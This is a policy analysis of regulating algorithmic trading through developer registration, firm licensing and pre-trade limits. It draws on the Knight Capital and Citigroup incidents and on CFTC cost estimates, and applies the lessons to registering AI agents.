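The rule does not require a firm to tell FINRA how many algorithms it runs, what they do or which developer is responsible for each. FINRA counted 639,723 registered representatives at 3,184 member firms in 2025, but that total includes everyone from stockbrokers to traders. Even the Securities Trader category does not separate people who write algorithms from those who trade by hand. If a faulty algorithm disrupted the market, FINRA could not identify who wrote it from the register and would have to trace the orders to a firm and ask.

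Outside developers are exempt from registration even if their software runs at hundreds of firms. Each firm that uses a bought-in algorithm remains responsible for what the algorithm does, as in Europe. But if 50 firms rent the same faulty program, each may have a registered employee monitoring it while the people who could correct it answer to no regulator. India's system covers such suppliers, at least those that sell to the public, because an exchange must admit them first.

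The rule also excludes algorithms that only suggest trades, such as a service that recommends a portfolio but cannot place the orders, either directly or through a linked system. A similar rule for AI agents would cover an assistant that sends a payment but not one that only drafts it. The difference matters less when people approve whatever the program suggests, since a bad recommendation can then reach the market almost as easily as a bad order.

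The rule also does not cover trading firms outside FINRA. In 2016, an exemption let many firms that traded only their own money stay out of FINRA, including some that relied heavily on algorithms. The SEC narrowed the exemption in 2023, which brought more of these firms, and therefore their developers, under the rule.

The effect on firms was hard to predict because nobody sent FINRA an estimate when it asked how many people would have to register and what registration would cost.

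### Licensing the firm or naming a manager

Japan registers the trading firm. Since April 2018, its Financial Instruments and Exchange Act has required high-speed traders to register with the Financial Services Agency, the country's financial regulator. The law applies when a computer decides trades automatically and the trader uses special arrangements to send orders faster, such as placing its servers next to the exchange's. Applicants must show that they have adequate finances and can manage their systems properly, and foreign firms need a representative or agent in Japan. Brokers may not accept high-speed orders from an unregistered trader. Companies that already hold a securities licence do not need to register again, but they must tell the regulator about their high-speed trading. Germany introduced a licence for high-frequency traders in 2013.

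Japan does not require the firm's programmers to pass an examination. The regime also excludes slow algorithms, even badly written ones. It would not normally cover the 50-day strategy, which does not need speed, but in the United States the strategy's lead developer would have to register.

The UK focuses on managers. Its Senior Managers Regime began with banks in March 2016 and spread to most other financial firms in December 2019. The most senior executives need a regulator's approval before they start, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the regulator can penalise that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

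A companion scheme covers staff below that level. The firm itself must certify every year that people in certain roles are fit to do their jobs, including anyone who approves the use of a trading algorithm or a change to one, or checks that it continues to comply with the rules. The UK therefore attaches responsibility to releasing an algorithm, rather than to making one as the US rule does. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification scheme from statute, so that regulators could replace it with something less burdensome.

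Suppose a high-speed algorithm floods an exchange with mistaken orders. In the United States, FINRA could discipline the lead developer as well as the firm. In the UK, the FCA could ask which executive was responsible for trading systems, and the firm would have to reconsider whether the person who approved the algorithm was still fit for the role. In Japan, the regulator could suspend the firm's registration, which would also stop any of its high-speed algorithms that were working properly.

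## Has either kind of registration reduced trading incidents?

The best evidence that registering people changes how they behave is about misconduct by financial advisers. Evidence about malfunctions, in which a trading system does something nobody intended, is thinner and consists largely of regulators' accounts of single failures. Two of these accounts, on Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, are detailed enough to assess which safeguards would have helped. Automatic limits on orders would probably have caught far more than a list of algorithms or a licence for developers, either of which would have caught very little.

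### What would count as evidence

To show that a scheme lowered the incident rate, a researcher must compare the rate with that of earlier years or of a market that never adopted the scheme. Suppose exchanges in one country record 20 mistaken-order incidents in the year before a scheme starts and 30 in the year after. If algorithms sent one billion orders in the first year and two billion in the second, the rate fell from 20 to 15 per billion orders. But if the rate fell just as far in a neighbouring country with no scheme, something else probably caused the improvement.

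Trading halts are an unreliable measure of algorithm failures, because exchanges stop trading in a share after an extreme price move, which bad news can also cause. Verena Ross, who chairs ESMA, said that halts in individual shares reached record levels in March 2020, when economies went into lockdown (Euronews, 2022). Several more came around Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The count would have risen in those weeks even if every algorithm had worked perfectly.

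Data on trading activity has also been poor. The Bundesbank's *Significance and impact of high-frequency trading in the German capital market* (2016) described the effect of high-frequency trading (very fast algorithmic trading) as "all but impossible to measure" until then, mainly for lack of data. Very large failures are also rare, so a few years without one after a new rule are weak evidence that the rule worked.

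The outcome a researcher measures also matters. Market quality means how cheaply people can trade and how closely prices agree across exchanges. Misconduct means that a person broke a rule. A malfunction may involve no misconduct, and a market with excellent prices on most days can still have a disastrous day.

### Germany's 2013 law and the quality of prices

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act, which took effect on 15 May 2013, used both models. It required high-frequency traders to obtain authorisation, a licence for the firm, and required firms to label each algorithmic order with a number identifying the algorithm behind it. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, trading venues also had to set a minimum tick size (the smallest step by which a price can move) and a ratio of orders to completed trades.

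Haferkorn (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading and its Role in Fragmented Markets*, tested how the Act affected prices. The same share often trades on several venues, and fast traders pull its prices together by buying where it is cheaper and selling where it is more expensive. Haferkorn measured the gap between the share's midpoints, the prices halfway between the best offers to buy and sell, on Deutsche Börse and Bats Chi-X Europe. In a comparison across countries, the gap for the largest German shares widened after the Act.

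The Act may therefore have made German prices slightly less consistent across venues, presumably by discouraging some of the trading that kept them together. Haferkorn compares countries before and after the Act, but measures market quality, and a wider price gap between two venues doesn't show whether faulty algorithms became rarer. The study also can't separate the effect of the licence from that of the labels, the tick sizes or the order ratio, because one law introduced them all.

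For *What is an algorithm?*, Coombs interviewed fifteen people involved in implementing the Act. The labels did not reveal market manipulation on their own, but they gave investigators a better starting point, according to The Regulatory Review's summary of Coombs's findings, *Evaluating Germany’s Success in Regulating High-Frequency Trading* (2016). Firms changed their algorithms as often as every few weeks, and whether they reported a change depended on how they interpreted "material change".

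The Act also seems to have strengthened the position of compliance officers. One of them described "early days" in which traders tested algorithms freely on the live market and brushed aside colleagues who tried to monitor them. Coombs argues that the Act gave those colleagues a mandate to enforce the law and a reason to learn the technology. If so, a register could prevent malfunctions indirectly, by making it harder to try out untested code on real markets. But the evidence comes from the recollections of people whose jobs the Act made more important, and the study doesn't compare the number of failures before and after the Act.

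Trading interruptions could also explain any fall in German incidents. The Act required trading venues to interrupt trading when prices became too volatile, but Deutsche Börse, the country's main exchange, had already been doing this for a long time (E-Finance Lab, 2013) and would have had that protection without the Act.

### Misconduct among licensed advisers

Studies of financial advisers test licensing more directly, because researchers can follow individuals over time. These studies are relevant to the dispute between FINRA and Susquehanna over examinations for developers.

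In 2010 the US qualification exam for investment advisers began covering less about rules and ethics and more technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used the change as a natural experiment, comparing advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the version with more ethics were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. The study covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019).

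Comparing colleagues in the same office removes much of the employer's influence, since both groups had the same managers and sales targets. It does not by itself remove generational differences, because anyone who passed the older version of the examination also qualified earlier. Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that the examination had changed advisers' sense of acceptable conduct, and not only their knowledge of particular rules or the kind of person who chose to qualify.

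This gives limited support to FINRA's case for educating developers. Everyone in the study had passed an examination, so the result shows that the content of an examination matters, not that having one is better than having none. An adviser who talks a pensioner into a risky fund for the commission makes a choice that a sense of right and wrong might have prevented, as does a developer who writes an algorithm to mislead other traders by spoofing. But a coding mistake is not a choice, and a stronger conscience would at most make a developer check the work more carefully.

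Licensing also does not prevent a good deal of misconduct. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied every US financial adviser from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had misconduct records, as did more than 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with records were repeat offenders. In a 2016 draft, Egan and colleagues estimated that prior offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

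About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other employers in financial services hired 44% of those who did, so roughly 72% of offenders were still working in finance. A licence can remove someone from an industry only if the supervisor is willing to withdraw it, and most of these offenders evidently kept theirs or did not need one.

The data include no unlicensed advisers, so misconduct might have been worse without licences. The study does show one clear advantage of registering people. Because there were records of everyone in the occupation and what each had done, Egan and colleagues could calculate a rate of misconduct and see who reoffended. The same rate can't be calculated for algorithm developers from FINRA's register, because it does not identify them separately.

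### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Knight Capital was a brokerage firm in New Jersey that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, received orders from other parts of the firm and sent out smaller orders to exchanges until it had filled the original ones. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure of 1 August 2012 had been building up for nine years:

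- In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature of SMARS called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
- In 2005, it moved the function that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded, and did not retest the feature. Power Peg would now keep sending orders after it had filled the original one.
- In July 2012, it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code reused an on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one. Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check.

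When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders became millions of orders, which traded 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell, and it lost more than $460 million.

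A register of algorithms would have done little to prevent the Knight incident. Under rules like India's, an exchange would have tested and approved the new code before use, but the new code worked on every server that had it. The register would have listed Power Peg as discontinued, because Knight believed it was. A duty to retest after material changes might have helped in 2005, because the SEC found that a retest could have exposed the problem with the counting function. But a firm has little reason to report a change to a feature it regards as retired.

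An algorithm ID would have been more useful once the orders started. An exchange could have traced them to SMARS and blocked it while Knight's staff were still looking for the cause. If the unwanted positions built up at an even pace, a block after ten minutes would have prevented more than three-quarters of them. Unless the register listed SMARS's functions separately, the block would also have stopped every legitimate order passing through the system, which carried at least 1% of US share trading.

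A licence for developers would probably not have covered the person who made the mistake. FINRA's later rule applies to the people mainly responsible for an algorithm, and the technician was only copying finished code onto servers. The examination does cover the rules on short sales, which Knight broke that morning. Many of the runaway orders were short sales that it had neither marked nor arranged to borrow shares for. But this happened because a server had the wrong code, not because a developer didn't know the law.

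Knight already had a firm licence, since it was registered with the SEC and belonged to FINRA. It was also subject to the SEC's 2010 market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above a preset financial limit. Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls and concluded that the firm complied. But they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Any scheme built on inventories risks the same failure, because even a complete and accurate list of a firm's controls does not show which controls are missing.

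Knight had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without looking for others. On the morning of the failure, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The SEC thought a second check of the servers, or a procedure for acting on those emails, could have prevented the failure. The firm licence had its main effect afterwards, when Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the market access rule.

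### Citigroup: a number in the wrong box

The Nordic share crash that led ESMA to examine firms' controls began with a typing mistake. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London investment firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one box for the value of the shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth over $7,000, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 companies.

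The trader did check the total. But the index price feed was not working, and the system used minus one in place of the price, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). (The authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms.) The total therefore appeared as minus 58 million, close to the expected figure. A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden.

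The bank's automatic controls removed most of the order in stages. The amounts come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024):

| Stage | Stopped | Still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The trader loads the order | Nothing | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Blocks on entry to the trading algorithm | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions while the algorithm is selling | $163 billion | $26 billion |
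| The trader notices and cancels, 14 minutes after the start | The rest, apart from $1.4 billion already sold | Nothing |

An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators later fined it £61.6 million in total.

The algorithm that sold the shares worked as its designers intended. It divides a large order into small pieces over the day, in line with the usual volume of trading. India's exchanges can fast-track this kind of algorithm. The algorithm would have sold the same $1.4 billion whether or not it was on an official list.

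Algorithm IDs did not help during those 14 minutes either, although European venues already had to keep them in their order records. Citigroup's execution desk searched the newswires to find out why prices were falling while the firm was selling. The desk was covering for the team that normally monitored the algorithm, and it did not pass on 284 alerts about the size of the orders.

Developer licensing is slightly more relevant, since the pop-up window was plainly badly designed. But the window was part of a system for entering orders by hand, so a rule like FINRA's would probably not cover its designers. An exam in securities law also would not reliably stop a trader from typing in the wrong box.

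Firm licensing came closest to preventing the crash, because it gave a supervisor the right to ask questions. The Prudential Regulation Authority told Citigroup in November 2019 that its controls fell below expectations. A year later, nearly a year and a half before the crash, it criticised a lack of preventive controls, including checks on orders before they reached the market. This was almost exactly the weakness that the trader's mistake exposed. In March 2021 Citigroup assessed itself against 11 issues that the authority had raised with the whole industry, found weaknesses on all 11 and listed 59 things to fix. The authority thought the firm had made considerable progress by November 2021, but its London desk still lacked the crucial limit when the crash happened the following May.

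Citigroup's internal records also show how a register can fall out of date. UK firms are supposed to know which algorithms they run, yet Citigroup's risk staff found applications and strategies missing from its inventory. Traders in one department did not know that the firm's procedures required approval to change a limit on the size of their price quotes, and they changed it about 985 times in 14 months without approval.

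In January 2021, managers asked engineers to switch off some risk checks in the bank's order router because another system already performed them. A software bug caused the change to switch off the control against duplicate orders too. That May, the router sent more than a million orders for a single share, at about 600 a second, until a support team stopped it. Requiring approval for each change would have been a weak defence, because the application would have described the harmless change the engineers meant to make.

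### Did automatic limits do the work instead?

The two cases suggest that pre-trade controls matter more for malfunctions than either kind of registration. At Citigroup, these controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the mistaken order, although nobody had foreseen this mistake.

Citigroup also offers something close to a controlled comparison. From May 2013, its New York desk had a hard block on the total value of an order, while the London desk for the same kind of trading had none. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that this limit alone would have stopped the whole $444 billion. The comparison would be stronger if the block had caught the same mistake in New York, but a limit on total value is simple enough that there is little doubt it would have worked.

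The same reasoning applies to Knight. The account that collected its unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $150 million a minute. At that pace, a working limit would have taken effect in about a second.

Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price move, protect other investors more than the firm at fault, because they trigger only after prices have moved. Ross called the Citigroup crash another example of the central role of circuit breakers. Deutsche Börse says circuit breakers and plausibility checks on orders contain the risks of fast trading, though as an exchange operator it has a commercial interest in that view.

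Limits may not deserve all the credit. Enforcement cases involve only failures, so they leave out any mistake that registration prevented, whether a well-trained developer avoided it or a compliance officer caught it while filling in a form. Limits also need people to maintain them. In March 2020, Citigroup staff raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the figure until after the crash two years later.

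Limits and firm licensing also depend on each other. The market access rule applies to brokers, and the UK's rules on trading controls apply to authorised firms, so regulators already have a list of firms they can require to install limits. Knight's failure shows that the duty alone is not enough. But without it, each firm would decide for itself whether to install limits, and many of the costs of a crash fall on others. On 1 August 2012, Knight's orders helped to move the prices of 37 shares by more than 10%, and some investors with no connection to the firm traded at worse prices as a result.

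Trading is comparable to only some of what AI agents do. A computer can compare a trading order's price, quantity and total value with set maximums. If the online shop also limited the total that its refund agent could pay out in an hour, that limit would protect the shop in the way Knight's unconnected limit should have protected Knight. But the agent also writes emails and edits customer records. An email that promises something the shop cannot lawfully deliver has no obvious number to check, so the trading evidence gives much less reason to rely on automatic limits for that kind of work.

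## What does each model cost the firms that must comply?

The most detailed estimates of what it costs to register algorithmic traders come from Regulation Automated Trading, a rule that never took effect. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed the rule in 2015, revised it in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something, such as oil, at an agreed price on a later date. In the revised version, the CFTC (2016) estimated that registering would cost a trading firm $2,106. The duties that would have come with registration could cost the firm more than 60 times as much.

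### The register that futures traders rejected

The CFTC began work on automated trading after US share and futures prices plunged and quickly recovered in the "flash crash" of May 2010, and after Knight Capital failed in 2012. Many firms that traded futures only with their own money had never had to register, because they held no customer funds. Its 2015 proposal would have made them register if they traded by algorithm and sent orders to an exchange without going through a broker. This was firm licensing, since the CFTC would have listed the firms and not their algorithms.

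The duties would have applied to these firms and to already registered firms that traded by algorithm. All of them would have had to install pre-trade controls, test every code change, monitor their algorithms in real time, report to exchanges every year and keep a repository of their source code. Staff of the CFTC and the Department of Justice could have inspected that code like any other business record, without a subpoena.

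The CFTC received 73 comment letters, 19 of them after a public roundtable in June 2016, and many objected to the number of firms the rule would cover. The CFTC expected it to cover 420 firms, about 100 of them newly registered. MFA, a trade association for investment funds, calculated that at least 1,270 fund managers and trading advisers would be covered if only half of those already registered used an algorithmic system. If each fund counted separately, the total could reach tens of thousands.

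Source code provoked the most argument. Firms considered it their most valuable property and feared that hackers would steal it from government servers. Some argued that inspection without a subpoena was unconstitutional. Others doubted that the CFTC had staff who could understand the code, or that the code would explain much without log files showing what the program had done. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the source-code rule the most important part of the proposal. Without it, regulators would have to reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone.

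The CFTC softened its proposal on both points in November 2016. The duties would apply only to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months, counting all products and exchanges together. That cut the expected number of firms from 420 to about 120. Firms would keep their source code, records of changes and log files for five years, but the CFTC could obtain them only with a subpoena or a "special call". The commissioners would have to approve a special call, but it would not require a formal investigation.

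The revised proposal set out what each duty would cost a firm:

| Duty | Cost at the start | Cost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | $2,106 | – |
| Pre-trade controls | $79,680 | – |
| Source code, change records and logs | $12,160 to $41,840 | $25,380 or $51,840 |
| Other compliance records | $5,130 | $2,670 |
| Certificates from software suppliers | $7,188 | $2,892 |
| Certificate of the firm's own compliance | – | $1,176 |
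| Cooperation with exchanges' reviews | – | $2,480 or $3,720 |

A firm with nothing in place would have paid about $136,000 initially and $35,000 to $62,000 a year. Registration accounts for less than 2% of the initial cost. These totals exclude the cost of the testing rules, which the CFTC had estimated separately in 2015.

These figures are rough. The CFTC's two estimates of the yearly cost of maintaining source-code records differ because it assumed a project manager would spend 36 hours a month on the work in one and three in the other. Industry representatives thought both estimates far too low. At the roundtable, one broker's representative expected the rule to cost that firm $1 million a year. Opponents of a rule have a reason to estimate high, and nobody had yet complied with this one. The CFTC put no figure on the benefits because it thought them too hard to quantify. The trading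 firm CTC complained that the only evidence of benefit in the 2015 analysis was the Knight Capital failure.

Another 27 letters followed, many arguing that the rules were too detailed and that the benefits did not justify the costs. In June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to drop the whole plan. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), they specifically rejected registering firms that held no customer funds, obtaining source code without a subpoena, and prescribing detailed risk controls.

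The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the proposal wrongly assumed automated trading to be riskier than other electronic trading, and that it would have locked in a list of controls drawn up in 2015. Commissioner Brian Quintenz said that exchanges and firms already had good reasons to control the risks. Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, replied that disruptions had continued. In autumn 2019, for example, message traffic in one interest-rate future reportedly increased tenfold before the exchange raised its penalties. Dan Berkovitz, the other dissenter, conceded that parts of the plan "may have been a bridge too far" but thought the rest worth keeping.

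The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), places the duties on exchanges. The commissioners adopted it in December 2020 by four votes to one, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Electronic Trading Rules* (2020). Mondaq's *Effective and Compliance Dates Set for CFTC Rule Amendments* summarises the rule's three principles. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions, must apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Exchanges had until 12 July 2021 to comply.

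Trading firms therefore escaped almost all the direct costs. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, noted that the rule reaches them only indirectly, through the exchanges. The exchanges may not have paid much either, since the CFTC believed their existing practices might already comply. Behnam asked whether the exercise was more than "creating a box to check". The CFTC had abandoned the register and kept the pre-trade limits, which have better evidence behind them. But an exchange sees only the orders sent to it, so it cannot enforce a firm-wide limit, the kind Knight lacked.

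### Costs under the rules that did take effect

FINRA had no estimates from firms, only anecdotal evidence that its registration rule for developers would affect significant numbers of staff at some of them. In its Federal Register filing, FINRA expected most of the cost to come from registration and continuing education, and noted that some firms might make developers pay for their own exams. The FIA Principal Traders Group argued that any registration requirement not reasonably related to a person's job makes it harder to hire and keep staff.

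FINRA's proposal drew six letters, while the two versions of the CFTC's Regulation Automated Trading drew 100. This may mean that firms expected licensing a few developers to cost them much less than the CFTC's rule, but it is weak evidence because many of the letters to the CFTC were about the secrecy of source code, not cost.

*Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* draws on interviews with 19 practitioners in 2021. They did not find it especially burdensome to keep an inventory of algorithms or to carry out the annual review that RTS 6 requires. They complained more about the price of market data, which firms need to check their trading for signs of abuse, and about software suppliers that had bought up their competitors. One manager said that brokers facing these data charges "try to cut corners as much as possible", and recalled that the firm had hired consultants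 about a month before the rules took effect and asked them to do the minimum.

All the interviewees came from the author's professional network, and they described pressures without giving totals, so the study cannot show what RTS 6 costs a typical firm. It suggests that a list costs little when a firm keeps it for its own use and can change entries without anyone's permission.

India's list requires much more, because each algorithm needs the exchange's permission and every order needs an identifier. Brokers had to change their systems before they could offer any registered strategy. They asked for more time, and the scheme applied to all of them eight months later than SEBI had planned. The delay shows that much of the cost comes at the start and falls on brokers, however few algorithms their customers use, though it does not measure that cost in rupees.

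### What makes the bill grow

Under system registration, the yearly cost depends on how many systems a firm runs, how often each one changes, and how much work each filing takes. The work per filing can matter most. The firm in the earlier example, with 40 agents that each change materially once a month, would make 480 filings a year. If each filing took a compliance lawyer one hour, at the CFTC's assumed cost of $96 an hour, the firm would pay about $46,000 a year.

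The CFTC's revised plan let a trading firm that used outside software rely on the supplier's certificate that the software met the rules, but the firm had to check the certificate and get a new one after every material change. An online shop might have to do something similar when an AI company replaces the model behind its refund agent. The CFTC estimated that the work for each certificate would take 36 hours of staff time, or $2,892. If each filing took as much work, 480 filings would cost nearly $1.4 million. Filings for two agents that changed monthly would cost about $69,000 a year, more than the highest yearly total for a firm under Regulation Automated Trading.

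These sums probably overstate the cost for a firm whose agents are alike. The CFTC expected a supplier's later certificates to take much less work than the first. If one new model changed all 40 agents, a supervisor could accept one filing for all of them. For its own estimate, the CFTC assumed one material change a year and asked the public whether that was realistic. MFA had already told the agency that some funds make minor adjustments to their trading software every day.

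A firm that must wait a week for approval to release an improvement also loses the benefit of that improvement for the week, and estimates based on staff hours don't include this loss. If the change corrects a fault, customers bear some of the loss too.

Under individual licensing, costs rise with the number of people who need a licence and with staff turnover. If a lead developer studied 60 hours for the exam on the firm's time, the firm would pay $4,500 in wages at the CFTC's rate of $75 an hour. For two lead developers it would pay $9,000, however many agents they ran. A firm licence costs about the same however often the software changes, but the firm must meet the licence conditions before it earns anything. That can deter new firms more than a filing fee would, particularly if the conditions resemble the CFTC's $136,000 list.

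### Who pays

Large firms can spread fixed compliance costs over more contracts. If compliance cost $62,000 a year, a firm trading 20,000 contracts a day for 250 days would pay a little over one cent per contract, while a firm trading 200 a day would pay about $1.24. The real gap could be wider, because large firms often have the required controls already. The FIA, the futures industry's trade association, told the CFTC in 2013 that most, if not all, large automated firms had them.

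Small firms also have fewer people to share the work. The Mercatus Center, a research centre often critical of regulation, objected to the CFTC's plan to separate the monitoring of algorithms from trading. It argued that this would in effect require every firm to have a dedicated compliance employee and would prevent small firms from using cheaper outside consultants. In the UK interviews, compliance staff at smaller firms said they struggled to fit the work in alongside customer complaints and checks on advertising. One senior manager thought some owners might leave the business because the returns no longer justified the risk.

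A threshold can exempt small firms but leave part of the work to others. The 20,000-contract threshold that the CFTC added in 2016 would have cut the total cost of trading firms' own controls from about $33 million to under $10 million. Brokers would still have had to apply controls to orders from firms below the threshold. In 2015 the CFTC estimated that such controls would cost a broker $49,800 for orders that customers sent directly to the exchange and $159,360 for other orders. Brokers would presumably have recovered some of this through fees, so small traders would have paid a share without registering.

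Thresholds also give firms a reason to stay just below them. The CFTC planned to count companies under common control as one, to ban firms from splitting their trading to avoid registering, and to release a firm from registration only after two half-years in a row below the limit. In the UK, one manager admitted that his firm had slowed some algorithms to avoid stricter requirements. If a register of AI agents charged for each entry, a company could save money by describing ten agents as one.

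Suppliers would have done much of the work under the CFTC's revised plan. The CFTC expected about 50 software companies to provide certificates, and the largest might have had several dozen registered customers, each making its own checks. The CFTC thought suppliers would very likely pass on the cost and some might stop selling to registered firms. An AI company whose model runs inside thousands of other firms' agents would face the same duplication on a much larger scale. The UK study proposes that regulators supervise software suppliers directly, so that a supplier could keep one inventory and arrange one outside review for all its clients. Suppliers' costs would rise, and they would probably charge more, but their clients would no longer each pay for the same checks.

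Hobbyists pay least under all these regimes. Some commenters feared that the CFTC's first proposal would catch individuals trading on their own account, but the CFTC did not expect any of them to reach 20,000 contracts a day. In India, people who write their own algorithms need not register them if they stay within the ten-order limit. FINRA's rule covers people who work for brokerage firms, not someone who writes a trading program at home.

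Exempting hobbyists is relatively safe in these markets because their orders pass through a broker, which can apply limits and recover the cost from its customers. A hobbyist's AI agent that sends emails or edits a website may have no intermediary. Exempting it would save the hobbyist money but might leave nobody responsible for controlling what the agent does.

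## How much work does each model give the supervisor?

A supervisor needs staff to check filings. If it must approve every material change to a registered system, the number of reviews it does each year equals the number of registered systems multiplied by the average number of material changes to each. Under firm licensing, the number of inspections equals the number of licence holders multiplied by the average number of inspections each receives. A firm that adds systems or updates them more often therefore creates more reviews under registration but no more inspections under licensing.

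### When agents change every week

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 firms each run 40 agents, for a total of 4,000. Reviewing one change takes two hours. Inspecting one firm takes 320 hours and happens once a year. Each official works 1,600 hours a year.

| Each agent changes | Filings a year | Reviewers needed under registration | Inspectors needed under firm licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
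| Every quarter | 16,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Every month | 48,000 | 60 | 20 |
| Every week | 208,000 | 260 | 20 |

The two models need the same number of staff when agents change four times a year, but registration needs 13 times as many when they change weekly. The break-even point depends heavily on the assumption that each review takes two hours. If each review took a full working day, registration would need 1,040 reviewers to handle weekly changes. The table leaves out the initial work of assessing all 100 firms before licensing them.

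Waiting times can grow faster than the workload. Suppose the supervisor hired 60 reviewers to handle monthly changes and the firms then switched to weekly ones. About 4,000 filings would arrive each week, but the reviewers could clear about 920. After four weeks, a new filing would wait about 13 weeks for a decision. After a year, it would wait more than three years.

Firms would soon respond to such a queue by combining several changes in one filing or deciding that fewer of their changes were material. If they followed the rule strictly, each agent could change only 12 times a year, the most that 60 reviewers can approve. The size of the supervisor's staff would then determine how quickly firms could improve or repair their agents.

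Filings would also arrive in bunches. If all 4,000 agents used the same AI company's model, a new version of that model could lead to 4,000 filings in a week. Sixty reviewers would need more than four weeks to clear them, even if they did nothing else. The supervisor could avoid most of this work by reviewing the new model once, but it would then miss any fault that appeared only when the model was combined with a particular firm's instructions and tools.

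### Notices that nobody reads

A supervisor can avoid the queue by accepting notices without approving them. A computer can store 208,000 notices a year at little cost, and firms do not have to wait. Ten officials checking a random selection, at two hours per notice, would read 8,000 a year, or about one in 26. An official would therefore have roughly a 4% chance of reading the notice of a dangerous change before the change caused harm.

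Unread notices are still useful after something goes wrong. If a model turns out to have a serious fault, a supervisor with a central list can search for every agent that uses that model instead of asking all 100 firms. This works only if the notices record the model accurately, and firms have less reason to be accurate when they know that nobody checks.

Unread warnings can also embarrass a supervisor. An authority that held an unread notice describing a dangerous agent would be in much the same position as Knight Capital with its ignored emails, and the public might reasonably have assumed that someone had read the notice.

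### Passing the work to exchanges and industry bodies

Financial regulators often delegate this work. In India, SEBI has the stock exchanges approve retail algorithms and relies partly on brokers to vet the providers. In the United States, the CFTC made the exchanges responsible for preventing disruptions after it abandoned its own register of futures traders, and the SEC leaves FINRA to register developers.

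An exchange is well placed to review algorithms because it already receives the orders, employs people who understand trading systems, and can block an algorithm that misbehaves. But it also earns money from trading, which gives it a reason to approve algorithms quickly and to be patient with its largest customers. Delegation also doesn't reduce the number of reviews. If India's retail algorithms changed every week, the exchanges would face the queue that SEBI avoided.

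FINRA avoids the queue by using an exam, because marking one more multiple-choice paper takes almost no work, but a pass gives FINRA no information about the algorithms the candidate will build.

AI agents have no equivalent of a stock exchange. The online shop's refund agent sends payments through one company and emails through another, and neither can see everything the agent does. The EU's AI Act divides the work between "notified bodies", which assess high-risk AI systems and must be independent of the provider and operator, and national market surveillance authorities, which check systems after they go on sale (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines.

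### The FCA's review of ten trading firms

The FCA leaves inventories inside firms and reviews a sample of them. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA says its staff first read each firm's latest self-assessment under RTS 6, its validation report and the supporting documents. They checked whether the firm had covered every part of RTS 6, how good the assessment was, and whether the evidence supported its conclusions. They then sent the firms a data request and examined particular areas more closely, partly in meetings. The FCA does not mention reading any of the firms' code.

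All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Most firms also had complete inventories of their algorithms. The more detailed ones described each algorithm's purpose and owner, who could operate it and where it traded, and some included its risk limits.

The firms introduced new algorithms gradually, in some cases starting with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Many firms fully reviewed an algorithm before using it in a new market, even if it had worked for years in another. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, material or not. Some also looked for changes that their staff had wrongly classed as immaterial, a useful check on a system that relies on firms' own judgement.

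The weaknesses were mostly in the people and paperwork that a supervisor depends on when it does not examine algorithms itself. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. At some firms, they knew too little to challenge how the algorithms traded, and some had a weak understanding of the pre-trade controls. Some self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6, including the training of compliance staff.

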